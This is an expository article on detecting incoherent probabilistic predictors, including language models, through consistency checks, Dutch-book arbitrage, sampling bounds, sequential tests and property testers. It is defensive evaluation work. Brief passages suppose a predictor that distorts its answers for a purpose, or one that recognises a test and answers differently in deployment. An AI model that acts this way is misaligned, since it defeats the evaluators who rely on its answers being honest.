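# Random checks and adversarial search for detecting incoherent predictors

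## Coherence, consistency checks and three ways to choose queries

A probabilistic predictor takes a statement about the world and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the statement is true. Weather services, bookmakers, panels of human forecasters and some AI systems do this. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, the AI safety organisation LawZero introduces a predictor it has designed. The sample input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also computes probabilities, but for which piece of text comes next, not for whether a sentence is true. To use a language model as a predictor, a tester asks it for a probability and uses the number in the reply.

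People usually judge a predictor by comparing its probabilities with what happened. For a question about 2035, that means waiting years, and some questions are never resolved. But probabilities for related questions constrain one another, so we can detect some errors without knowing the outcomes. For example, a predictor that gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain tomorrow has made an error, because the two probabilities should add up to 1.

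A predictor is coherent if all its stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution. This means we can assign a nonnegative weight to every possible outcome, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the probability the predictor gives each statement equals the total weight of the outcomes in which that statement is true.

### The checks

A consistency check is a small set of related questions whose answers must satisfy a known rule. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) define a check by two relations. The first is between the questions, and a person can verify it. For instance, one question may be the negation of the other. The second must then hold between the true answers, so it should also hold between the predictor's answers.

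| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A′), where A′ is the same event in other words | 0.30 and 0.45 |
| Monotonicity | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.5 for winning the World Cup, 0.4 for surviving its group stage |
| Additivity | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both happen | 0.2 and 0.3, against 0.6 for "A or B" |
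| Conditional rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 0.4 × 0.5 against 0.9 × 0.3 |

The conditional rule, usually written P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A), holds because each side equals the probability that A and B both happen. In the last row of the table, one side is 0.20 and the other is 0.27.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, some of them inequalities. For example, the probability of "A and B" can be no larger than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no smaller than P(A) + P(B) − 1. Another rule splits a probability by cases: P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)(1 − P(B)). Checking this rule takes four questions, while checking negation takes two.

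A consistency check is valid only if its questions have the logical relation it assumes. One pair in the benchmark of Fluri and colleagues asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below half "by 2035" and whether it will do so "before 2035", which could be read as slightly different deadlines. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that a few may be unsound. Paleka and colleagues generated their questions automatically and used a second model call to reject any set that lacked the intended structure, such as one with a "negation" whose detailed terms did not negate the original.

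Real systems also give answers that vary slightly. An election model may put a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard it for that. Testers therefore set a tolerance and count a violation only when the answers break a consistency check's rule by more than that amount. The tolerance Paleka and colleagues use corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. The choice of tolerance is a convention, so readers need to know it to interpret a count of violations.

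### De Finetti's theorem and the guaranteed profit

Each check tests one consequence of coherence. We can test all the consequences at once for a given list of answers by treating the answers as prices. If a predictor gives an event probability p, then a bet that pays $1 if the event happens should cost p dollars, and the predictor should accept either side of the bet at that price. This idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

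A Dutch book is a set of bets at a predictor's stated probabilities that loses the predictor money whatever happens. The smallest example is in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology. Someone assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. A bookmaker sells this person a bet on each for 51 cents, and each bet pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one bet will win, so the person spends $1.02, gets back $1 and loses two cents.

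Prices that violate additivity also allow a Dutch book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments explains. Suppose A and B can't both happen. If the price of a bet on "A or B" is less than the sum of the prices of separate bets on A and B, the bookmaker sells the separate bets and buys the combined one. If it is more, the bookmaker does the reverse.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states de Finetti's theorem for a finite list of events: no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities if and only if they extend to a probability measure on all the events built from the list with "and", "or" and "not". So every Dutch book proves incoherence. The other direction is more useful to a tester, because if the answers on the list admit no Dutch book, no other test of the same answers could expose an incoherence in them.

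*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits de Finetti himself with a geometrical explanation for this. Each possible world is represented as a point whose coordinates are one for each event that is true in it and zero for each event that is false. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which form a shape with the worlds at its corners. For an event and its negation, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the line segment between them. The forecast (0.51, 0.51) lies just off that segment. When a forecast lies outside the shape, the direction to it from the nearest point of the shape determines a Dutch book, in which the bettor sells bets on overpriced events and buys bets on underpriced ones, in proportion to the error in each price.

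For a long list of events nobody wants to look for the bets by hand. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the best ones with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist. Let the events be E₁ to Eₙ, with stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The events together divide the possible outcomes into atoms, the finest outcomes that the list can tell apart. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in atom j, and 0 otherwise. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from inconsistent prices, puts a stake bᵢ on each event, and a negative stake is a bet against it. The guaranteed profit is

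max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the arbitrageur's gain if atom j is the actual one. Taking the minimum over atoms gives the gain in the worst case, and taking the maximum over stakes gives the largest profit the arbitrageur can guarantee. Without the limit on total stakes, the arbitrageur could increase any guaranteed profit above zero indefinitely by betting more.

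The worked example uses forecasts of stock returns. The variable z is a stock's return on the next day, in units of its recent standard deviation, and its range is divided into four bins with edges at −1, 0 and 1. A language model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the bin from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the bin from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the combined range from −1 to 1. The probabilities for the two bins add up to 0.7833, so the probability for the combined range is 0.0334 too high to be consistent with them.

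The arbitrageur buys a third of a unit on each of the two bins and sells a third of a unit on the union. If the return lands in either bin, the payout from one purchase covers the payout owed on the sale. If it lands outside both, no bet pays anything. Either way, the arbitrageur keeps the difference in prices, which is 0.0334 ÷ 3, or 0.01113 per unit staked.

That figure also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the two smaller answers by 0.01113 each and lowering the large one by the same amount makes the parts add up to the whole. Smaller changes would not be enough, because the three together must remove a discrepancy of 0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar prove in general that the guaranteed profit equals the largest gap, on any listed event, between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent forecast.

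The proof first replaces the worst atom for the arbitrageur with the worst probability distribution over atoms. This doesn't change the arbitrageur's guaranteed profit, because an average cannot fall below its smallest member. The minimax theorem then allows the distribution to be chosen before the arbitrageur's bets. Against a fixed distribution, the arbitrageur does best by betting the whole unit on the event with the largest mispricing, and the expected profit equals that mispricing. The distribution that minimises this profit is the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is measured by the largest error on any event.

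Other measures of profit weigh errors differently. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation differ from the required sum of 1 by 0.10, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but their formula gives about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. Their scheme also handles conditional questions by adding a third resolution, "none", for when the condition fails.

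The linear program can catch incoherence that small checks miss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a predictor gives each a probability of 0.4. Any two of these add up to 0.8, which is possible, so a check of two candidates at a time finds nothing. But all three add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. Selling a third of a unit on each candidate brings in 0.4 and costs a third whoever wins, for a sure profit of about 0.067.

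A result of zero from this check shows only that the predictor is coherent on the listed events, because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, adding events can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it. Lists also grow quickly. Four bins give 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, four bins on each of four days give 256 atoms, and thirty logically unrelated yes-or-no questions give more than a billion. The time to solve the program grows only moderately with the number of atoms, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of questions, so the tester has to choose what to ask any predictor of practical interest.

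### What coherence leaves open

These checks don't require knowing the right answers. The tester writes questions that are related in a known way, and then needs only the predictor's replies. Fluri and colleagues developed their framework with superhuman systems in mind, where no person could supply the right answers. When the replies break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which one.

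Coherence does not imply accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives probability 1 to every event that includes that outcome and 0 to every other event. The answers fit a single distribution, so no Dutch book exists against them, but they are useless. An evaluator who wants to know whether a predictor is good therefore has to check more than coherence.

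Philosophers have argued for decades over what a Dutch book shows about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the objections: people can refuse to bet, clever bookmakers may never turn up, and incoherent prices that guarantee a loss would guarantee a gain if the bets were reversed. These objections bear on whether incoherence is irrational, but they are much weaker against using Dutch books to measure incoherence, since nobody places the bets and the profit only expresses a distance from coherence.

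Another objection from that literature does apply here. Suppose a statement is a logical truth but nobody has proved it. A forecaster who assigns it any probability below 1 is exposed to a sure loss, even though 0.5 may be the sensible answer on the evidence. Full coherence requires knowledge of every logical relation, which no reasoner with finite time has, and testers can check only the relations they know about.

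Coherence is also a property of answers, and Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether a language model's answers correspond to "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. Andrews recommends that testers give the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, Scientist AI, built around a predictor without goals of its own. The system would use the predictor's estimates of harm to decide whether to release an answer, so its safety depends on those estimates being honest. A predictor that distorted its answers for some purpose might contradict itself, and a tester could then catch it without knowing the true answer to any question.

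### Three ways to choose queries

The simplest method is to draw checks at random. The tester fixes a query distribution, which gives each possible check a probability, then draws checks from it independently and counts the violations.

A second method uses a theorem about property testing to choose its queries. A property tester is a randomised procedure that examines only a small part of an object. It accepts every object that has a given property and, with high probability, rejects every object far from having it. Here the property is coherence, and a predictor's distance from coherence, ε, is the smallest share of its answers, weighted by a stated distribution, that would have to change to make it coherent. The theorem gives the query budget, which is the number of questions the tester may ask the predictor.

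The third is adversarial search, in which the tester uses optimisation to find queries that make violations as large or as frequent as possible. Fluri and colleagues did this for chess programs with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate positions by trial and selection. For language models, the searcher is often a red-team model, another model trained to provoke failures.

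All three methods can prove incoherence, since one genuine counterexample is enough. They differ in what a tester may conclude after finding none. The predictor may be coherent, or the test may have missed the incoherence. Distinguishing these cases requires a detection guarantee, which is a proven lower bound on the chance of catching any predictor of a stated kind. It has the form "if the predictor is of kind K, then m questions expose it with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is the maximum risk of a miss.

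The bound has to hold for every predictor of that kind, including one whose contradictions all lie where the tester is least likely to ask. The description of the kind must also specify whether the predictor's answers can depend on earlier queries. Many proofs assume a stateless predictor, whose answers depend only on the current query, so their guarantees don't apply to a predictor that keeps track of what the tester has already asked.

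## What a random sample of checks can prove

Suppose a tester draws m checks independently, and each has probability r, the violation rate, of being a violation. Each check then passes with probability 1 − r, so all m pass with probability (1 − r)^m. That is the chance that the test misses the problem entirely. To keep it at or below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ [−ln(1 − r)], which is about ln(1/δ) ÷ r when r is small.

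For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs 299 checks to catch a violation if the violation rate is 1 in 100, about 3,000 if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million if it is 1 in a million. The same arithmetic applies to any kind of failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gets 299 for tests that look for harmful outputs.

The derivation assumes that each check has the same chance of being a violation, whatever the results of earlier checks. This is true if the checks are drawn independently and the predictor is stateless. It is not true if the tester picks ten question templates and fills each with 300 different names, because checks from the same template tend to pass or fail together.

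### The bound after a clean test

The same formula gives an upper bound on r. If m checks find no violations, the 95% upper bound is about 3/m, because any higher rate would give that result less than 5% of the time. The bound is 10% after 30 clean checks and 0.1% after 3,000. Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

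A reported violation rate of 0% means little without the number of checks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) says that readers also need to know the sampling rule, the behaviour counted and the error criterion, and that a "0%" may be a small positive rate rounded down.

The bound is a cautious upper limit on r, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions may make those decisions worse, and recommends a full probability distribution over r that uses all the available information. For example, someone who starts by considering every value of r equally likely should expect a rate of 1/(m + 2) after m clean checks. For 3,000 checks that is about 0.03%, a third of the upper bound.

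Kaur measures how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs by comparing how likely that result is at two possible failure rates. A clean run of 3,000 checks is about 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is useful evidence but not decisive. With 520 checks the ratio is only 1.3. Clean runs give very little evidence about rarer failures. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 checks is less than twice as likely at half that rate as at the full rate.

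### When the test finds some violations

If k of the m checks are violations, the exact upper bound on the violation rate is the largest rate r at which the probability of k or fewer violations is at least δ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that this bound is valid. The probability of a low count falls as the true rate rises. So the true rate can exceed the bound only if the count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of that count or a lower one is below δ. This happens in at most a fraction δ of tests.

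Software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. The matching lower bound, which *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses for pass/fail tests, is the δ quantile with parameters k and m − k + 1. These are the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits. For 3,000 checks and δ = 0.05, the upper bounds are:

| Violations found | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
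|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.258% |
| 10 | 0.333% | 0.565% |

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a promised maximum violation rate as kept if the whole 95% interval lies at or below the maximum, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. If the promised maximum is 0.1% and the tester runs 3,000 checks, the promise counts as broken with eight or more violations and undetermined with seven or fewer. Even zero violations in 3,000 checks can't show that the promise was kept, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. The tester would need about 3,700 checks without a violation.

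### What the bound covers

The bound limits how often violations occur, not how large they are. Suppose a predictor gives 0.95 to both an event and its negation on one check in a million, and is coherent on all the others. A test of 3,000 random checks will miss this with probability 99.7%. The same test will almost certainly catch a predictor that exceeds the tolerance only slightly, but does so on one check in a hundred. Random sampling therefore gives no useful limit on the largest violation, Δ, unless the tester has another reason to think large violations are common.

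Even a low violation rate can produce many violations when a predictor is used heavily. Suppose the rate is one in a million, and users ask a billion sets of related questions with the same frequencies as the tester. They will see about 1,000 violations, almost always between 900 and 1,100. Yet the 3,000-check test had only a 0.3% chance of finding even one. Its clean result is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, or a million violations in a billion uses. The tester would need about 3 billion clean checks to show with 95% confidence that users should expect no more than one violation in a billion uses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average.

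The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of the tester's checks concern medicine, and the predictor violates 5% of those and no others. The overall violation rate is then 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 checks has a 22% chance of finding no violations. A hospital that asks only medical questions will see a violation rate of 5%, which is 100 times the overall rate.

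We can still transfer the bound if we know how different the two distributions are. If no check is more than B times as likely in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most B times the rate in the test. For the hospital, B is 100, so 3,000 clean checks give an upper bound of 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. The bound is this loose because only about 30 of the checks were medical. If users ask something that the tester could never have drawn, B is infinite and the test gives no bound. The transfer also fails for a predictor that recognises the test and answers differently in use.

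### Weighting checks by harm

Some contradictions matter more than others. Financial auditors have the same problem, because an error in a large transaction costs more than an error in a small one. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of a company's total reported value that is wrong. One of its sampling rules picks transactions with probability proportional to their value.

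For consistency checks, the tester can assign each check a stake, meaning the harm a contradiction there would do, and draw checks in proportion to their stakes. The share of violations in the sample then estimates the share of the total stake that lies on violations, and the 3/m bound applies to that share. Suppose 1% of the checks account for half the total stake. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 checks from this group if drawn with equal probability, and about 1,500 if weighted by stake. If the weighted test finds no violations, violations account for at most 0.1% of the total stake, and therefore at most 0.2% of the stake within the group. The 30 checks from the unweighted test would give a bound of 10%. Choosing the stakes is difficult, because a contradiction that nobody thought dangerous will rarely be drawn.

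### Importance sampling

A tester may also want to know the violation rate under one distribution but draw from another, for instance because violations seem more common among medical questions. Importance sampling corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of check x under the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability under the one the tester uses. Let v(x) be 1 if x is a violation and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is

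r̂ = (1/m) × Σ v(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

A violation that the tester made 50 times as likely counts for a fiftieth. On average the estimate equals the true rate, provided q gives some probability to every violation that can occur under p. Its variance is

(1/m) × [E(v(x) p(x)/q(x)) − r²],

where E is the average under p. The variance is small if the tester samples violations much more often than they occur under p.

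In the medical example, the true rate is 0.05%. With 3,000 plain draws, the standard error is 0.041 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. If the tester makes half the checks medical, each violation gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the standard error falls to 0.0057 points. Plain sampling would need about 51 times as many checks for the same precision.

The ideal sampling distribution q draws only violations, in proportion to their probability under p. The resulting estimate has zero variance, but using q requires knowing where all the violations are. For audits, Shekhar and colleagues approximate the equivalent rule by using a score that predicts which transactions contain errors.

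A poor q can be worse than plain sampling. Suppose legal questions, like medical ones, make up 1% of the distribution and have a 5% violation rate, so the true overall violation rate is 0.1%. The tester concentrates on medicine and draws a legal check only once in 10,000. About 98.5% of tests with 3,000 checks will then find no legal violation and typically estimate about half the true rate. In the remaining tests, a single legal violation, weighted by 100, pushes the estimate above 3%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

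The standard remedy is to take some of the draws from the original distribution. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), a share 1/B of the draws comes from that distribution, so no weight can exceed B. For example, if half the draws come from it, no violation can have a weight above 2.

The same method can estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to one fixed question. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that plain sampling will almost certainly return an estimate of zero if the answer is rare enough. Angell and colleagues sampled from altered copies of language models that were more likely to produce harmful text, then reweighted the results. They matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reweighting the texts requires the probability of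 each one under both the original and the altered model, which a tester often can't get from a commercial system. To reweight checks, the tester needs only the two query distributions.

### Stopping early and choosing the next check

All the bounds so far assume that the tester fixed m in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive, then stop if the answer seems clear or add more checks if it doesn't. This can invalidate an ordinary significance test. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps recomputing a p-value, the usual measure of evidence against a hypothesis, will eventually reject the hypothesis even if it is true.

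Tests based on betting avoid this. Suppose the tester wants to show that the violation rate is below ε. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each check that it will pass. After check i, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λᵢ(ε − Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass, and λᵢ is the size of the bet. If the rate is really ε or higher, this factor averages at most 1, so the tester has no way to win on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The tester can look after every check and stop when the wealth reaches 20, and the overall risk of a false conclusion stays at 5%.

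With ε = 0.001, the largest allowed bet is 1/(1 − ε). Each pass then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − ε), so the wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 passes. A test with a fixed sample size needs the same number, so looking at the results early requires no extra checks if there are no violations. But a single violation reduces the wealth to zero. With bets of 0.5, the tester needs about 6,000 passes to reach 20 if there are no violations, and each violation halves the wealth, which takes about 1,400 more passes to make up.

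The tester may also use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), the tester can change both the sampling probabilities and the bet before each draw, but not after seeing its result. Importance weights correct each result for the sampling probabilities. Li and colleagues use the same correction and limit the bets to 1/B, so that a heavily weighted violation can't make the wealth negative.

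An auditor who picks checks by hunch doesn't know how likely each check was to be picked, and so can't correct for the selection. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a sample can't be used to measure average performance, but can still be used to test whether a system falls below a required standard on some sufficiently large group of questions. They tried this on a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category, and their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group could expose it in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with less effective strategies often passed flawed systems, so a pass depends heavily on the auditor.

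Li and colleagues consider a developer who fixes each failure after finding it. They bound the probability that the next test shows a kind of failure not yet seen, and the bound holds whenever the developer stops testing. On records of coding agents with 538 categories of failure, bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. If testing found no failures, 29 sessions would be enough for a 10% bound on the failure rate. Most of the extra sessions are needed because new kinds of failure keep turning up.

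### Predictors that answer randomly

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can produce violations even if its average answers are coherent. Suppose a model's answers to a question and its negation both average 0.5, but each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.057, so if the tolerance is 0.1, about 8% of checks will be violations. If the tester averages ten answers to each question before checking, there will be practically none.

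Whether the 8% counts as incoherence depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who asks each question once does get contradictory answers, so for them it counts. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) takes this view. It asks every question 20 times and uses another model to sort the answers into groups that contradict one another. A tester interested in the model's underlying judgment wants to remove the noise first.

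Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates the two by asking the same questions in three wordings. For each check, the residual is the gap between a model's direct probability and the one implied by its answers to the separate cases. Potash measures it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Each residual is a persistent part plus wording noise with variance σ². An average over three wordings still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so

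(persistent part)² ≈ average of (mean residual)² − σ²/3.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average absolute residual, 0.26, but the correction lowers GLM's figure more. On the questions with three wordings, counting only the persistent part reduces the figure from about 0.33 to 0.11 for GLM and from about 0.40 to 0.28 for Gemini. Potash concludes that averaging would remove most of GLM's incoherence but not most of Gemini's. The 95% intervals for the persistent parts overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini), so the evidence that Gemini is persistently incoherent is stronger than the evidence that the two models differ.

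Repeating one wording isn't enough to reveal this kind of noise. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B to the same factual question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Even when models always chose the most likely next word, repeated runs differed in up to 4.9% of cases.

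Some incoherence has little to do with randomness in a model's answers. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs. Averaging the answers over the five runs lowered their measure of guaranteed profit only modestly compared with its average over the separate runs, and such averaging can never raise it above that level.

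Repeats also use up the tester's limited queries. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a test score into variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to the same question. Averaging repeats reduces only the second part. For a fixed number of queries, a tester who wants to estimate the average residual of single answers does best to ask more questions, once each. Repeats are worthwhile when the tester needs to know why the answers conflict.

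### Testing many rules at once

If a predictor answers deterministically and the logic of a check is sound, a violation cannot be a false alarm. False alarms can arise when the tester makes a statistical claim, such as "this model breaks the negation rule more than 1% of the time". If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 21 have a 66% chance.

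The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, and it works even when the tests are related. Potash applied it to all 21 comparisons between pairs of seven models. The correction requires relatively few extra checks, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. To have 95% confidence that ten rules all have violation rates below 0.1%, a tester needs about 5,300 clean checks per rule, compared with 3,000 for a single rule tested alone.

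Betting tests offer another way, and *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes how to merge several sequential tests into one valid test. For example, the tester can divide the starting wealth equally among ten rules, bet on each that its violation rate is above the permitted limit, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20 times the starting amount. If only one bet gains, its share must grow 200-fold, the same threshold Bonferroni would set. If the predictor breaks several rules too often, the gains add up and the alarm can come sooner, but the alarm doesn't identify which rules are responsible.

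## Query budgets from property testing

A random test that finds no violations limits the violation rate r, but not the distance from coherence ε, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the predictor coherent. Half of a predictor's answers may have to change even though only one check in a thousand finds a violation. Property testing deals with this by choosing the query distribution carefully. If every predictor at distance ε or more has a violation rate of at least r under that distribution, then about 3/r checks will find a violation in any such predictor with 95% probability. The hard part is finding a distribution for which r isn't tiny.

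### What a property tester promises

Fischer, Lachish and Vasudev (2015), in *Trading query complexity for sample-based testing and multi-testing scalability*, define a test by a distance ε, an error probability δ and a number of queries q. The tester asks at most q questions and must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answers have the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.
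- Soundness: if more than a share ε of the answers would have to change to have the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition gives no guarantee for predictors in between. With ε = 0.1, a predictor that would have to change 5% of its answers may pass or fail, so a pass never proves full coherence.

A tester has one-sided error if it always accepts answers that have the property. It can then reject only when it has read a witness, which is a set of answers that no function with the property could have produced. A tester with two-sided error may also reject on statistical evidence. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 outcomes will occur and a predictor gives each of them probability 0.002. The probabilities add up to 2, and half of them would have to change to make the predictor coherent. Any 500 of them add up to only 1, so a tester with one-sided error needs 501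 answers to reject. A tester with two-sided error can read ten answers at random and reject if all of them are at least 0.002. A coherent predictor can give 0.002 or more to at most half the outcomes, so the tester would wrongly reject it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

Papers often set δ at 1/3, so a reader who wants a lower risk of error has to repeat the test. With one-sided error, a single rejection is conclusive, so three runs reduce the risk of a miss to 1/27. With two-sided error, the tester has to take a majority vote, and it takes 23 runs to bring the risk of a wrong answer below 5%.

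A non-adaptive tester chooses all its queries before it sees any answer, while an adaptive tester can use earlier answers to choose later queries.

The probabilities in these definitions come only from the tester's own random choices. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, state the requirement this way for any given function. The guarantee therefore holds even if an opponent studies the tester's algorithm and designs the worst possible predictor for it. However, the opponent must fix every answer before the tester makes its random choices, because the definition doesn't cover opponents that alter answers during the test.

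### A thousand deadlines

Suppose a predictor gives the probability that people will land on Mars by the end of week t, for each of the next 1,000 weeks. A later deadline includes all the earlier ones, so the forecasts must not decrease. We write them in thousandths, so 501 means 0.501.

One faulty predictor gives the forecasts 501, 502, …, 1000 and then 1, 2, …, 500. Every forecast in the first block is higher than every forecast in the second, so a correct list could keep only one of the blocks, and half the answers must change. But only one of the 999 pairs of neighbouring weeks is a violation, the step from week 500 to week 501. A tester who draws neighbouring pairs at random would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, which is more work than reading the whole list.

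Comparing two weeks drawn at random from the whole list solves this problem, since about half of all pairs are violations. But this test rarely catches a predictor that swaps every two neighbours: 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, and so on. One answer in each swapped pair has to change, so again half the answers are wrong, but only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs are violations, or 1 in 999. *Sublinear Time Algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Tam, 2024) uses both patterns to show why these simple tests fail.

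Drawing neighbours half the time and random pairs half the time would catch both predictors. An opponent could respond with a list whose violations lie at a middle distance, such as 30 weeks, so the tester needs a query distribution that covers every distance.

### The binary-search tester

Ergün and colleagues found a simple one. The tester picks a week at random and reads its forecast. It then searches for that number as if the list were in order:

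1. Look at the middle of the list. If the number there is too low, continue in the later half. If it is too high, continue in the earlier half.
2. Repeat with the middle of the remaining part until the number turns up or nothing remains.
3. Reject if the search doesn't end at the week where the number came from.

If two weeks have the same forecast, the tester treats the later one as slightly higher. Each run on a list of n forecasts takes 1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉ queries, or 11 for 1,000 weeks (Goldreich, 2016, *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity*).

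With the two-block predictor, the search starts at week 500, where the forecast is 1000. Suppose the tester has picked week 750, where the forecast is 250. Because 250 is less than 1000, the search goes to the earlier half and never finds week 750. The same happens for every week in the second block, so the run rejects with probability 1/2.

With the swapped predictor, week 499 has forecast 500 and week 500 has forecast 499. If the tester picks week 499, it looks at week 500 first, finds 499, and moves on to later weeks, although the 500 it is searching for is one week earlier. In every swapped pair, the search for one of the two weeks passes through the other and goes in the wrong direction from there, so again half the weeks fail.

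| Order of forecasts | Answers that must change | Random neighbours that violate | Random pairs that violate | Binary searches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501…1000, 1…500 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, … | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

To prove that this works for any list, we call a week good if the search for its forecast succeeds, and bad otherwise. If i and j are good weeks, with i earlier, both searches start at the same middle week. At the last week k that they share, the search for i goes earlier and the search for j goes later (or one of them stops there). So the forecast for i is no higher than the one for k, and the forecast for k is no higher than the one for j. The forecasts for the good weeks are therefore in order, and changing only those for the bad weeks would repair the list. If a share ε of the forecasts must change, at least a share ε of the weeks are bad,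 and each run rejects with probability at least ε.

For a 95% chance of rejection, the tester needs about 3/ε runs. The table gives the largest number of queries this can take.

| Share of answers that must change | Runs | Queries for 1,000 forecasts | Queries for 1,000,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 55 | 105 |
| 10% | 29 | 319 | 609 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,289 | 6,279 |

At a distance of 1%, a tester given 1,000 forecasts would do better to read the whole list, but one given a million needs to read well under 1% of them.

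The tester doesn't have to be adaptive. The week it picks determines which weeks a successful search would visit, so it can ask for all of them at once. Adaptivity wouldn't help much either. *Spot-Checkers* proves that testers which only compare answers need on the order of log n queries, and *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) describes later work that extended the bound to all testers, including adaptive ones.

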